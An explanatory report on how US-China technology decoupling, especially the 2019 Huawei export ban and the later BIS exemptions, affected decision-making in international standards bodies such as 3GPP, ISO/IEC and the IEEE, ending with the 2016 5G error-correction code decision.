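# What US-China technology decoupling did to international technical standards bodies

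## How international standards bodies decide, and what decoupling means

A technical standard is a written specification for a product, process or service, precise enough that different people who follow it get compatible results. Engineers from rival companies, sometimes joined by government officials, write many of the most important standards together in committees run by organisations called standards bodies. Since 2018 the United States and China have set about reducing the technological ties between them, a policy known as decoupling, but their companies and officials have continued to meet in these committees. How far the dispute could affect a committee's work depends a good deal on who votes, how many votes a proposal needs and what the chair may decide alone.

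### What a standard is worth

Many standards are interoperability standards, which make things fit together. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, give two examples: the shipping container, whose fixed dimensions let any port stack and lift it, and TCP/IP, the protocols that a computer and a server use to exchange a web page. Management-system standards instead prescribe how an organisation runs a process, such as handling risk, and an auditor can certify the organisation against them. When countries fail to agree on an interoperability standard, the result is fragmentation, meaning incompatible standards in different markets. For example, electrical sockets differ between countries, so manufacturers build several versions of one product and travellers carry adapters.

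A committee commonly takes eighteen months to three years to develop a standard, and companies contribute their engineers' time. They do so partly because a company whose own technology becomes the standard has a head start on competitors who still have to learn it, and partly for royalties. A standard-essential patent covers technology that any product following the standard must use. Manufacturers therefore need a licence, and the owner could in principle charge ruinous royalties or refuse to license a rival.

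Standards bodies try to prevent this. Under the directives of ISO and IEC, the two largest general standards bodies, whoever proposes a standard must ask the holder of any such patent identified in the standard to state that it will negotiate licences worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms (ISO/IEC, 2026). Without that statement, the committee needs special authorisation to continue. The parties settle the price between themselves. 3GPP, the partnership of seven regional standards organisations that writes the specifications for mobile networks, has a looser arrangement. Each company follows the patent policy of its regional organisation and should declare its essential patents there as early as possible.

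Most international standards are voluntary. Sheehan and Feldgoise regard this as the most important safeguard in the system, since an industry can ignore a bad standard that some faction has pushed through. The safeguard weakens once a government writes a standard into law. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers technical regulations, the mandatory rules that a product must meet before it can be sold. Under Article 2.4, a government drafting such a regulation must base it on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly complete. It may depart from the standard only where the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as national security. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues such an objective and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle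 to trade.

The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards qualify, but a WTO committee has adopted six principles for recognising an international standard: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. This leaves room for abuse. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider the procedures of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) weak, and point out that Chinese actors could get a domestic standard approved there. Beijing could then require every company selling in China to follow it as an "international" standard. They give no example of this happening, so it is better treated as a known weakness than as an established practice.

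### Four ways of organising a standards body

*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), a book chapter on who leads the committees in information and communication technology, divides standards bodies by type of member: countries, companies, individual professionals, or an informal group of experts. All four kinds aim at consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition. ISO, IEC and 3GPP define it in almost the same words, and all three note that it need not imply unanimity. Someone therefore has to judge whether an objection is serious and lasting enough to matter. This is nearly always the chair, which is why governments and companies care who the chairs are.

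The ITU is a United Nations agency with 194 member states. Article 3 of its constitution gives each state one vote at its conferences, its assemblies and the meetings of its study groups, the committees that draft its standards, so China has the same vote as Luxembourg. Companies can join as Sector Members, take part in adopting the standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations, and supply chairs, but formal votes still follow the rule of one vote per state. Such votes should be rare, because a study group chair first seeks the views of those present and authorises a vote only as a last resort. The sector's assembly appoints the chairs for at most two terms and has to weigh geographical spread and the participation of developing countries along with competence. According to *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, equal votes make bodies of this type "extremely prone to lobbying",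 because a state's vote bears no relation to how much it contributes to a standard or uses it.

ISO and IEC also work by country, but each country sends a national standards body instead of its government. For the United States this is the American National Standards Institute, which answers largely to industry. China's member is a state agency. A national body chooses, committee by committee, whether to take part as a participating member, with a duty to vote, or to observe. Every national body, whatever its status in the committee, may vote on the two late drafts of a standard. In May ISO (2026) announced that a single rulebook would govern both organisations from 5 October 2026, and under it a draft must pass two tests:

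- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by any country, are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments, so a country that objects for political reasons must still give technical ones. Suppose 30 participating members vote and nobody else does. Twenty votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds test, but the ten against are a third of the total, more than the quarter allowed, so the draft fails. In this case a draft effectively needs three-quarters of the vote, and eight negative votes are enough to defeat it. If 20 countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, the same ten negatives fall to a fifth of the total and the draft passes. Countries that have never attended a meeting can therefore decide whether a standard is approved.

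An ISO or IEC chair has no vote and must set aside any national position. The secretariat, a national body that runs the committee's administration, nominates the chair, subject to approval by higher bodies. The new rulebook encourages secretariats to look for candidates outside their own country. The chair's power comes before the vote, when drafts circulate for comment and the committee's leadership alone decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but may then record it and carry on. A country that disagrees can appeal.

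A company joins 3GPP through one of its seven regional partners, two of which are in Japan and one each in China, Europe, the United States, South Korea and India. It then takes part directly rather than through a national delegation. Under the working procedures in force since January 2026 (3GPP, 2026), a technical group that cannot reach consensus may vote, and a proposal passes if 71% of the votes cast are in favour. Each member on the voting list has one vote, and members must attend meetings to get on the list and stay on it. A large company can hold several memberships through its subsidiaries, but since 2024 the rules have capped the votes of any one corporate group.

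If 100 members vote, a proposal needs 71 votes to pass, so a group of 30 can block a rival's proposal but cannot pass its own. A simple majority is not enough either. If 60 members prefer solution A and 40 prefer solution B, the chair must hold a separate yes-or-no vote on each, and both will fail unless some members accept their second choice. If some do, the order of the votes may decide the result, and the chair chooses that order. Abstentions reduce the number of votes needed both to pass and to block a proposal. If 20 of the 100 members abstain, 57 votes are enough to pass it and 24 are enough to block it.

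When a small minority persistently opposes a clear majority, the chair can also declare a working agreement, which provisionally adopts the majority's approach so that work can proceed. The minority can force a vote by challenging the agreement at least a week before the designated meeting. Approval still requires 71% in favour, so the objectors need the same 30 votes in 100 to block it, but they now have to organise against work already under way.

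A candidate for chair needs 71% on the first ballot, but in the last round, between two candidates, the one with more votes wins. Fifty-one members out of 100 can therefore elect a chair but can't pass a specification on their own. The rules limit this majority's power with two-year terms, restrictions on chairs and vice-chairs from the same region, and a secret ballot for dismissal. A coordinating group above the technical groups gives each regional partner one vote and also requires 71%. Five of the seven partners are just enough, so neither the Chinese nor the American partner can block a decision there alone if all seven vote.

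**Individual professionals.** The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose 802.11 working group writes the Wi-Fi specifications, treats its standards as the work of individual members. Engineers take part under the norms of their profession, although in practice many also speak for the employers who pay for their travel. Each working group's charter defines consensus. The group elects its chair or the committee above it appoints one; in 802.11, election takes a simple majority of the votes cast. Chairs must be objective and may not make motions, but they have considerable influence because they control the distribution of drafts and have a say over who takes part.

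**Informal expert groups.** The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's core protocols and has no formal membership or voting. Anyone may join a mailing list and argue, and the organisation expects people to speak for themselves, not their employers. The chair decides when the group has reached rough agreement, often from e-mail alone, and may accept or reject contributions. Senior officers called area directors appoint the chairs. A committee drawn at random from volunteers selects the area directors, which makes it hard for a company to secure an area director's job for one of its employees. Participants have several times accused IETF chairs of favouring their employers' proposals. In the cases that *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* covers, the appeal bodies found no conflict of interest, though those bodies come from the same community. Because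 there are no votes to count, a company gains nothing by registering more members and has to persuade the chair and the mailing list.

### Decoupling and the problem of dating its effects

Technology decoupling is the deliberate reduction of technological ties between the United States and China through export controls, bans and domestic substitution. The main measures on both sides are as follows.

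- August 2018: the US Congress bars federal agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.
- May 2019: the US Commerce Department puts Huawei on its Entity List, the list of organisations to which nobody may supply controlled goods, software and technology without a licence.
- August 2020: Washington tightens the Huawei controls on chips that foreign factories make with American technology.
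- December 2020: China's first comprehensive export control law takes effect.
- September 2022: a Chinese directive, Document 79, tells state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027.
- October 2022: Washington restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.
- May 2023: Beijing bars operators of critical infrastructure from buying the products of Micron, an American maker of memory chips.
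- August 2023: Beijing starts to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need.
- April 2025: Beijing adds seven rare-earth elements to its licensing system.
- November 2025: each government suspends some of its newest controls for a year.
- January 2026: Washington moves from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200.

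Export controls, equipment bans and substitution programmes are not aimed at standards bodies, but export controls affect them because the controls cover technical information as well as goods. An engineer who explains a design to a colleague from a listed company may be making an export. Equipment bans and substitution programmes affect standards more slowly, if at all, by shrinking the foreign market that makes a shared standard worth having.

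Chinese participation in the committees was growing before 2019, so the changes after that year can't all be attributed to decoupling. By Sheehan and Feldgoise's figures, China took part in 465 ISO technical committees and subcommittees in 2005 and in 668 in 2021, and most of that period came before talk of decoupling. Beijing began to overhaul its standards system in 2014. Chinese policy had already promoted home-grown alternatives to Western standards for third- and fourth-generation mobile networks, so the wish for independence also predates decoupling. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) compares more than two decades of ISO and IEC records with measures of national innovation and attributes China's rise mostly to the growth of its economy and its innovative output. Companies that sell more equipment and hold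 more patents send more engineers to meetings, regardless of US policy.

A change that continues an older trend is therefore weak evidence. A break in the trend soon after a particular measure is better evidence, especially if it appears only in the bodies the measure applied to. The best evidence is a direct trace of a measure, such as the statement of compliance with US export regulations that 3GPP chairs briefly had to make in 2019, which Chinese economic growth would not have produced. Even a clear break can have more than one cause. In May 2020, a year after the Huawei listing, 3GPP adopted emergency rules because the pandemic had stopped its delegates from travelling, so attendance figures from those years reflect closed borders as well as export controls.

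## The US export ban on Huawei and the committees it sat on, 2019 to 2022

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List, to restrict Huawei's access to American products and know-how. Huawei was then taking part in more than 400 standards bodies, according to Gesmer Updegrove, a Boston law firm that advises such organisations. The restrictions also applied to the committees because of how American law defines an export.

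### How a trade listing reached the committees

The Export Administration Regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover technology as well as goods and software. Technology here means the information, written or spoken, that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. An engineer's explanation to a foreign colleague can therefore be an export, even if they are in the same room. Much commercial technology can normally be shared without a licence. But almost everything the regulations cover requires a licence if it is going to a company on the Entity List, and BIS announced that it would refuse licences for Huawei by default.

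The main exception to the regulations is for published information, meaning anything the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. A finished standard usually qualifies, but the work leading to it often does not, because most bodies open their meetings, drafts and mailing lists only to members. Gesmer Updegrove's *Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei* (2019) advised standards bodies that an American participant could listen to anything a Huawei engineer wanted to explain, but could not answer a technical question. It also advised that a body could keep Huawei as a member, but could not let it see minutes or drafts containing American technology, even if the body intended to publish the result later. Open-source software projects avoided most of these restrictions because their developers discuss and store code in public.

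BIS softened the listing within days. A temporary general licence, running from 20 May to 19 August 2019, allowed companies to keep dealing with Huawei "as necessary for the development of 5G standards" in a recognised international body. BIS (2019) named eight such bodies as examples, including 3GPP, the ITU, ISO and the IEEE. A company that relied on the licence had to write and keep a certificate explaining how it qualified. The licence covered only 5G standards, and lawyers could not tell whether BIS thought work on other standards was harmless or meant to ban American companies from doing it with Huawei.

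### What the standards bodies did in 2019

The IEEE is a New York corporation, so its officers had to obey the regulations wherever its members met. Its Standards Association was the first to respond, and its *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual*, issued three days after the listing, told members that Huawei's engineers could attend meetings, submit proposals and vote. The association reasoned that sessions were open to anyone who paid the fee, so whatever participants disclosed there was already public. However, Huawei's staff had to stay out of technical discussions in leadership meetings, and anyone who talked to them privately did so at their own legal risk. The association reissued the rules on 23 May with small changes of wording.

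IEEE guidance of 22 May 2019 barred Huawei employees from acting as peer reviewers or editors for its journals. Reviewers receive unpublished manuscripts, so the exception for public information did not clearly apply. A screenshot of an e-mail with this instruction to editors-in-chief spread on Chinese social media, and the IEEE confirmed the policy on 29 May, according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* (2019). Chinese scientists protested strongly. On 2 June the IEEE's president, José Moura, told members in *A message from the IEEE President* (2019) that talks with the US government had cleared the matter up and that the restriction was over. The IEEE's replacement guidance, *Statement on Participation of Members/Volunteers from BIS Entity List Entities* (2019), still warned that an e-mail or a conversation could count as an export,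 and that violations could bring large fines or prison.

Several industry alliances restricted Huawei more directly, though briefly. These are associations of companies that write or certify specifications for particular products.

- **Wi-Fi Alliance**, which certifies Wi-Fi equipment. Newspapers reported on 24 May that it had restricted Huawei, and Huawei's name was on its public list of members on 29 May.
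- **Bluetooth Special Interest Group**, which approves Bluetooth devices. It suspended Huawei's membership, and its website listed the company again on 29 May.
- **SD Association**, which sets standards for memory cards. It "temporarily modified" the membership, in the words of a Huawei representative, and had restored Huawei to its list by 29 May.
- **JEDEC**, which writes standards for memory chips. Here Huawei acted first and suspended its own membership on 17 May. JEDEC listed it again twelve days later.

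The Paper (2019), a Shanghai news site, found Huawei on the Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and JEDEC membership lists on 29 May, and Android Authority's *HUAWEI was reinstated in the SD Association* (2019) covers the memory-card group. The press described this as reinstatement. But the Wi-Fi Alliance explained in its *Statement on U.S. Department of Commerce Order* (2019), dated the same day, that it had never revoked Huawei's membership and had temporarily restricted its participation in activities covered by the order. It did not announce an end to that restriction. A company could evidently be listed again before its engineers returned to meetings, so the few days of exclusion that the press counted are a minimum.

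In the United States, the legal risk mostly fell on individual members. INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, told its members that its lawyers were studying the listing but that each member would have to decide for itself whether it could take part. None of the newly listed companies belonged to INCITS, but their US subsidiary did, and the listing didn't cover it because it applied only to affiliates abroad. Congress took up this gap much later. In its *Letter to Futurewei* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP accuses Huawei's US arm of advancing the parent company's aims in international standards bodies while presenting itself as independent. The accusation relies on press reports.

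3GPP did not suspend any members. At its plenary meetings in Newport Beach, California, in early June 2019, it added a statement on dealing with Entity List companies to the reminders about patents and competition law that open its meetings. 3GPP's *TSG SA Meeting #SP-94E* shows that by December 2021 the statement no longer appeared in its usual place after the competition reminder.

Companies themselves made larger changes. Reuters' *Some big tech firms cut employees' access to Huawei, muddying 5G rollout* reported that Intel, Qualcomm and InterDigital, three American companies with a large stake in mobile technology, had limited their employees' contact with Huawei. LG Uplus, a South Korean operator, told Reuters that it was voluntarily avoiding Huawei's staff except when installing or maintaining equipment. The restrictions mostly concerned informal conversation, which matters a good deal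 in 3GPP. Mike Thelander, an analyst who follows its meetings, told Dano (2019), in *5G Standards Group Struggles to Balance Tech with Politics*, that delegates settle many contentious or narrow questions in corridors during coffee breaks, or at the back of the room during the plenary. Such conversations between Huawei and American companies had now stopped.

Huawei was limiting contact too. A Western operator told Thelander that Huawei did not want to deal with the operator's American employees or hold conference calls with anyone in the United States at the time, whatever their nationality. Thelander guessed that Huawei was protecting its negotiations with Washington, and perhaps acting partly out of spite.

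However, Signals Research Group's *RAN#84 Standardization Update* (2019), Thelander's report on the Newport Beach meeting, concluded that politics had kept no company away and had so far done no obvious damage, though it had changed how companies dealt with each other. Two major American operators had missed the previous plenary, in Shenzhen in March, apparently because they worried about how attending would look. The Entity List can't explain their absence, because Huawei was not listed until two months later.

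### The advisory opinion and the first exemption

In August 2019 BIS extended the temporary licence but removed the clause on 5G standards, having decided that existing regulations already allowed enough. At the same time it published its interpretation of those regulations, the BIS's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019). If a listed company was involved, an American participant needed a licence to disclose controlled technology or software in any of these ways:

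- in a working group, committee meeting or call that was not public;
- in e-mails within a standards body, or through a closed document store;
- by showing blueprints, schematics or prototypes;
- in a talk or demonstration behind closed doors;
- in position papers or drafts that nobody intended to make public.

BIS allowed exchanges without a licence only if they were made public, whether the organisation was a formally recognised international body or a private consortium.

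Many standards bodies could not easily make their drafts public, because their patent policies bind only members. If a body put its drafts on an open website to satisfy BIS, an outsider who had never agreed to the policy could read them, claim a patent on something in them, wait until manufacturers had committed to the standard, and then demand as much as the manufacturers would pay. ConsortiumInfo, a website on standards law whose author had helped 26 standards bodies petition BIS for an exemption, described the dilemma in August 2019. If a body barred Huawei, it would lose a major contributor to 5G. If it admitted Huawei under rules that turned out not to be open enough, it and its members could be breaking the law. If it opened everything, members worried about patents might leave.

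Other lawyers saw less to worry about. Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer at Akin Gump, told FreightWaves that most technology that engineers release in international standards work is clearly published, and that participants with good legal advice could be confident that the Entity List did not affect them. Ecma International, a Swiss-based body that writes computing standards, took the same position about its own work in its *Statement regarding standardization activities* (2020). In 2022 BIS agreed that many releases in standards work would count as published, but it would not accept this as a general rule. The outcome depended on how cautious each company's lawyers were. According to Gesmer Updegrove, some bodies decided that they complied and admitted Huawei, while some American members decided otherwise and "self-isolated".

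In June 2020, BIS withdrew the advisory opinion and created an exemption for Huawei and its affiliates, by then 114 of them. American participants could now share two kinds of technology without a licence: EAR99 technology, which the regulations cover but which is not on the Commerce Control List, and technology on that list that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. These are the least sensitive categories, and companies could have shared them with Huawei without a licence before May 2019. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage* described the rule as a return to the earlier position for standards work but not for commercial dealings. Edison Lee, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, told the South China Morning Post that BIS changed course because it was too late and too expensive for any country to develop its own 5G standard.

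The exemption applied only inside a "standards organization", a term that BIS borrowed from a circular on how federal agencies should use private standards. To qualify, a body needed open procedures, a balance of interests with no dominant party, due process, an appeals procedure and decision by consensus. An established body like 3GPP could meet these conditions, but a smaller consortium might have to rewrite its constitution. Gesmer Updegrove complained that several of the conditions had no bearing on whether technology was public.

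BIS received 22 relevant comments, 18 of them from associations and industry organisations, including several standards bodies. All supported the rule in general, but most said the rule had not removed the uncertainty. Eight pointed out that companies on the Entity List other than Huawei also sat in standards bodies. Almost all wanted BIS to extend the exemption beyond Huawei, usually to every listed company, though one asked only for companies working on artificial intelligence. Eleven wanted the exemption to cover software, because engineers often write a trial program to show how a proposed feature would perform. Six complained that they had to keep checking membership lists against the Entity List as it changed.

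One comment described a problem specific to bodies organised by country, such as ISO and IEC, where delegates must declare the country they represent but need not name their employer. An American engineer might therefore speak at length before learning that another delegate worked for a listed company, or might never learn it.

### Nokia's pause in the O-RAN Alliance

The gaps in the 2020 rule caused trouble in 2021 in the O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications that would let a mobile operator combine antennas, computers and software from different suppliers at one site. In a traditional network, a single supplier provides nearly everything, and Huawei is one of the few companies able to do so. American officials were eager to support the alliance because they hoped open specifications would help new American suppliers compete with Huawei.

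AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT Docomo and Orange founded the O-RAN Alliance. By autumn 2021 it had 237 members, 44 of them Chinese, according to Lee-Makiyama and Baker in *US Sanctions Against Chinese 5G*. Three of the Chinese members, Inspur, Kindroid and the chipmaker Phytium, were on the Entity List. In September 2021 Nokia suspended its technical contributions because it feared it might be breaking US sanctions. Nokia is Finnish, but it has a large American business, and its American employees could have been personally liable.

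The June 2020 exemption did not help Nokia. It applied to Huawei, and the three listed members had no connection with Huawei. It covered bodies with open and balanced procedures, whereas the alliance's founders held vetoes and kept its specifications confidential until they chose to publish them. It also covered technology but not software, and the members were jointly writing a code library that the listed companies could read. Lee-Makiyama and Baker contrast this with 3GPP, where companies contribute to a common specification but each writes its own product code.

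Nokia resumed work after the alliance made its procedures more transparent, and possibly after American officials assured the company that it did not risk prosecution, as the trade news site Light Reading (2022) reported. The alliance did not expel the listed companies and its founders kept their vetoes, which made other members uneasy. The legal question stayed open for another year. This is the clearest case of export controls directly affecting a committee. American sanctions on companies of little importance to the standard had led a European company to stop work in a body that the US government favoured.

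### The exemptions of 2022 and 2024

BIS replaced the rule in September 2022. It had concluded, in the BIS's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), that losing American participation and leadership in standards bodies was a greater threat to national security than releasing some low-level technology to listed companies. The new exemption depended on what people were doing, and no longer on the kind of organisation they were doing it in. A release qualified if it met three conditions:

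1. The technology or software was in one of the two low-level categories, or was specifically for cryptography.
2. Someone released it for a "standards-related activity", such as developing, revising or applying a standard.
3. The participants intended to publish the resulting standard.

This let in the O-RAN Alliance, which keeps its drafts confidential but publishes its finished specifications. BIS argued that the third condition also limits the risk of leaks, presumably because a company is unlikely to put secrets into a document that anyone can read. Sharing more sensitive technology still required a licence, as did talking to a listed company about anything other than a standard. John Strand, a Danish telecoms consultant, called the change great news for the alliance's Chinese and Russian members. The Russian members included Skoltech, a Moscow university that the US had added to the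 Entity List the month before because of its ties to the Russian military.

The 2022 rule lifted only the licence requirements imposed under the section of the regulations normally used for the Entity List. It therefore did not cover more than 400 organisations that BIS had listed under other sections since June 2020. BIS amended the rule again in July 2024, after receiving nine relevant comments (BIS 2024). One commenter had warned that, unless BIS broadened the exemption, the commenter's legal department would keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend.

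The 2024 rule removes qualifying releases from the regulations altogether, whereas the earlier versions only waived the licence requirement. The categories of technology are the same, but the exemption now also covers work on published standards, such as testing whether products conform to them, and standards that governments make compulsory, such as those for aircraft. It was again an interim rule, open to comment until September 2024.

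| Measure | Listed companies it covered | What participants could share | Where or when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary licence, May 2019 | Huawei and 68 affiliates | What 5G standards required | Recognised international bodies |
| Advisory opinion, August 2019 | All | Published information only | Any body, if the exchange was public |
| First exemption, June 2020 | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Low-level technology | Bodies with open, balanced procedures |
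| Second exemption, September 2022 | All those listed under the usual section | Low-level technology and software, and cryptography | Any work towards a standard meant for publication |
| Third exemption, July 2024 | All | The same | As in 2022, and work on published standards |

Additions to the Entity List should now affect committees less than they did in 2019. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) explains, for example, that in September 2025 BIS extended its licence requirements to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the rule for a year from that November. Such a rule may make it harder for engineers to know which companies count as listed, but they do not need to know if the technology is low-level and the standard is for publication. Each company still has to classify what it discloses. ATIS,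 the North American partner in 3GPP, tells its members that compliance is their own responsibility and refers them to their lawyers.

### Whether the ban cost American companies influence

In May 2020 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *Huawei Trade Ban Killed America's Voice in Global Standard Setting Organizations*, which argued that in standards bodies the restrictions hurt only American companies. There is good reason to expect this, because Huawei needed no American licence to present its own technology, while an American rival might need one to reply with a counterproposal. If the rival stayed silent, Huawei's proposal faced one fewer objection.

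By 2024 BIS largely agreed, writing that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies and that these bodies had begun to see the United States as a less suitable place to hold meetings. It particularly blamed the presence of listed companies other than Huawei, so it was largely describing damage done after June 2020. However, its evidence came mostly from companies and associations that wanted a broader exemption and so had reason to stress the harm. Their accounts of legal doubt and reluctance are believable, but in the comments that BIS summarised they rarely said which meetings a company had missed or which proposals it had withdrawn.

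*Who steps into the void?*, a study by Qingqing Chen of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, is the best attempt to measure the sanctions' effect inside 3GPP. Chen asked which other companies gained when the sanctions disrupted cooperation between Huawei and American companies. The disruption came from outside the committees, so the other companies' actions there could not have caused it, which makes a before-and-after comparison more convincing. Chen followed the proposals of 67 active third-party companies through 535 meetings of 3GPP and found that these companies became more influential in two ways.

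A company could gain from the split in two ways. The first was substitution, in which its technology replaced what one of the estranged sides had supplied. It gained more if it was already socially familiar with the companies involved. The second was brokerage, in which it connected the two sides. The brokerage effect was weaker where the two sides' technologies were close to each other, perhaps because engineers who work on similar things need less help following each other's work.

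Both findings fit Thelander's account of the corridors in Newport Beach. If a Qualcomm engineer could no longer discuss a compromise with a Huawei engineer over coffee, someone from a third company could talk to each of them in turn. But Chen's summary of the study reports the direction of these effects, not their size, and a gain for third parties does not show who lost. Huawei may have lost as much as the Americans did, since it had also told its staff to keep their distance. The pandemic also makes the findings harder to interpret, because it ended corridor conversations for everyone in 2020.

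American companies kept important positions, which is evidence against the idea that they lost their voice. 3GPP's *TDocs (written contributions) at meeting* (2019) records that a Qualcomm employee and an Intel employee reported as chairs of two of the main working groups on radio technology at the Newport Beach meeting, three weeks after the listing. ITIF (2021) itself compared patents, written submissions and leadership posts in 3GPP and the ITU, and headed its next section "If the Metrics Do Not Show a Reason to Panic, Why Be Concerned?" But a chair may not push an employer's proposals, and counts of submissions can miss a loss of influence, such as when an engineer attends every session but no longer joins the conversation that settles the matter.

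American companies kept attending and chairing 3GPP meetings, so "killed" is too strong a word for what happened there. They had a temporary licence for 5G work from almost the first day until August 2019. They are most likely to have lost influence in the following ten months, when they worked under the advisory opinion, but nobody has identified a 3GPP decision from that period that went against an American company because its engineers could not speak. Lasting harm is more plausible in smaller and more closed consortia, which had no exemption that fitted them until 2022.

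## Voting blocs in 3GPP: the 2016 decision on 5G error correction and what followed

While American companies worked out what they could legally say to Huawei, politicians in Washington worried about how Chinese companies voted in standards bodies. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, quote Senator Chris Coons, who warned in a proposed amendment that more Chinese leaders in these bodies could increase the risk of "block-voting". The best-known incident was in 2016, when 3GPP was choosing error-correcting codes for 5G. Lenovo, a Chinese maker of computers and phones, first backed the code the American chipmaker Qualcomm wanted and then the one Huawei wanted. Lenovo's switch came three years before the Huawei listing, so decoupling can't have caused it.

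Bloc voting means that members from one country or corporate group vote together for reasons other than their own technical or commercial judgement. Two Chinese companies that vote the same way may simply agree. To establish that a bloc existed, one has to show that some members would otherwise have voted differently, and meeting minutes are rarely enough to show that.

### What LDPC and polar codes do

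Every radio link is noisy, so a phone receives some bits wrongly or not at all. An error-correcting code adds extra bits, calculated from the message, that the receiver uses to find and correct the errors. These bits take up capacity, so a good code needs few of them. The phone must also be able to decode the message quickly without draining its battery. Third- and fourth-generation networks used turbo codes for data, but the engineers planning 5G wanted speeds that were hard to reach with turbo decoders.

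Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes use many small rules, each requiring a particular handful of bits to contain an even number of ones. If a rule covers three bits and the receiver has clearly received a 1 and a 0 but cannot make out the third, the third must be a 1. A block may contain thousands of bits, and each bit falls under several rules. The receiver starts with an estimate of every bit and revises its estimates until all the rules hold. A chip can check many rules at the same time, which makes LDPC fast on long blocks of data such as video.

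Polar codes, which the Turkish information theorist Erdal Arıkan published in 2009, make some positions in a block very reliable at the expense of others. For example, to send two message bits, *a* and *b*, the transmitter sends their sum (0 if they are the same, 1 if they differ) and then *b* itself. If each transmitted bit has a one-in-two chance of getting lost, the receiver fails to recover *a* three-quarters of the time, because it needs both transmitted bits. Once it knows *a*, it can work out *b* from either transmitted bit, so it fails only a quarter of the time.

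Repeating the step with four bits gives failure rates of about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. With hundreds or thousands of bits, most positions become either almost perfect or almost useless. The transmitter puts the message in the good positions and fills the bad ones with zeros, which the receiver knows in advance. The receiver has to recover the bits in order, because each depends on the ones before it, and this is slow for long blocks. On short blocks the receiver has time to follow several possible sequences at once and keep the best, and polar codes then perform very well.

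A mobile network sends long blocks on its data channel, which carries what the user asked for, and short blocks on its control channel, which carries instructions such as which frequencies a phone should use next. Using a different code for each channel is therefore technically reasonable. It also divides the royalties between the two codes' patent holders, because every 5G phone and base station has to include whatever 3GPP chooses.

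### Gothenburg, Lisbon and Reno

The 3GPP working group on the radio signal, RAN1, discussed error-correction codes for 5G in Gothenburg from 22 to 26 August 2016 (3GPP, 2016). LDPC, polar and turbo codes were candidates for the data channel. Supporters of polar codes argued that all three performed about equally on long blocks and that polar codes did best on blocks of 80 to 1,000 bits. Supporters of turbo codes stressed how easily these codes adapt to different block sizes.

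The group put off the decision until its next meeting, though LDPC was evidently already ahead. AccelerComm and others' *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) reproduces the chairman's notes, which include a request for companies to supply any missing details, "especially focusing on LDPC (in view of the situation in this meeting)".

Huawei (2016) announced on 8 October, two days before the next meeting opened, that polar codes had reached 27 gigabits per second in a field trial. It said the technology could meet the needs of all three main uses planned for 5G. It was therefore still hoping to win the data channel, and the control channel it eventually got was a fallback.

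In Lisbon, from 10 to 14 October, European, South Korean and Japanese companies opposed both Huawei's solution and an LDPC-only one, so the disagreement did not divide neatly into China and the West. AccelerComm and others' *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) is a joint proposal from a British decoder designer and Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC, Sony and others. These companies thought polar codes were a significant risk because nobody had yet built them into a commercial product. But they also doubted that LDPC alone could handle the full range of block sizes efficiently, and proposed combining it with turbo codes.

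The Chinese companies were divided too. According to *global 5G standards*, a digest of Chinese press reports, Lenovo vice-president Huang Ying later said that Lenovo had supported LDPC over polar codes in both Gothenburg and Lisbon because it was the more established technology, and that many other Chinese companies had done the same. Huang said the Lisbon meeting accepted LDPC for the larger blocks at around three in the morning and left the choice for smaller blocks unresolved.

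Huawei and Lenovo discussed their differences after Lisbon. When RAN1 met again in Reno, Nevada, from 14 to 18 November, Lenovo supported polar codes. So did ZTE, China Mobile, China Telecom, Coolpad, OPPO and Xiaomi, according to a Chinese developer's blog post, 阿米尔C's *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, which also credits foreign supporters. The post is a weak source, though it gives the 3GPP document number. Turbo codes were still being considered for short blocks, and AccelerComm's *On the hardware implementation of channel decoders for short block lengths* (2016) compared all three candidate codes.

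The group reached a compromise late one evening. It chose LDPC for mobile broadband data and polar codes for the control channel in both directions, according to a participant's comment under 3G4G's *5G New Radio NR Architecture Options* (2016). An analyst who had attended called it "an agreement of sorts" in Signals Research's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016). The compromise has lasted, and 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025) records that the current 6G study takes both codes as its baseline.

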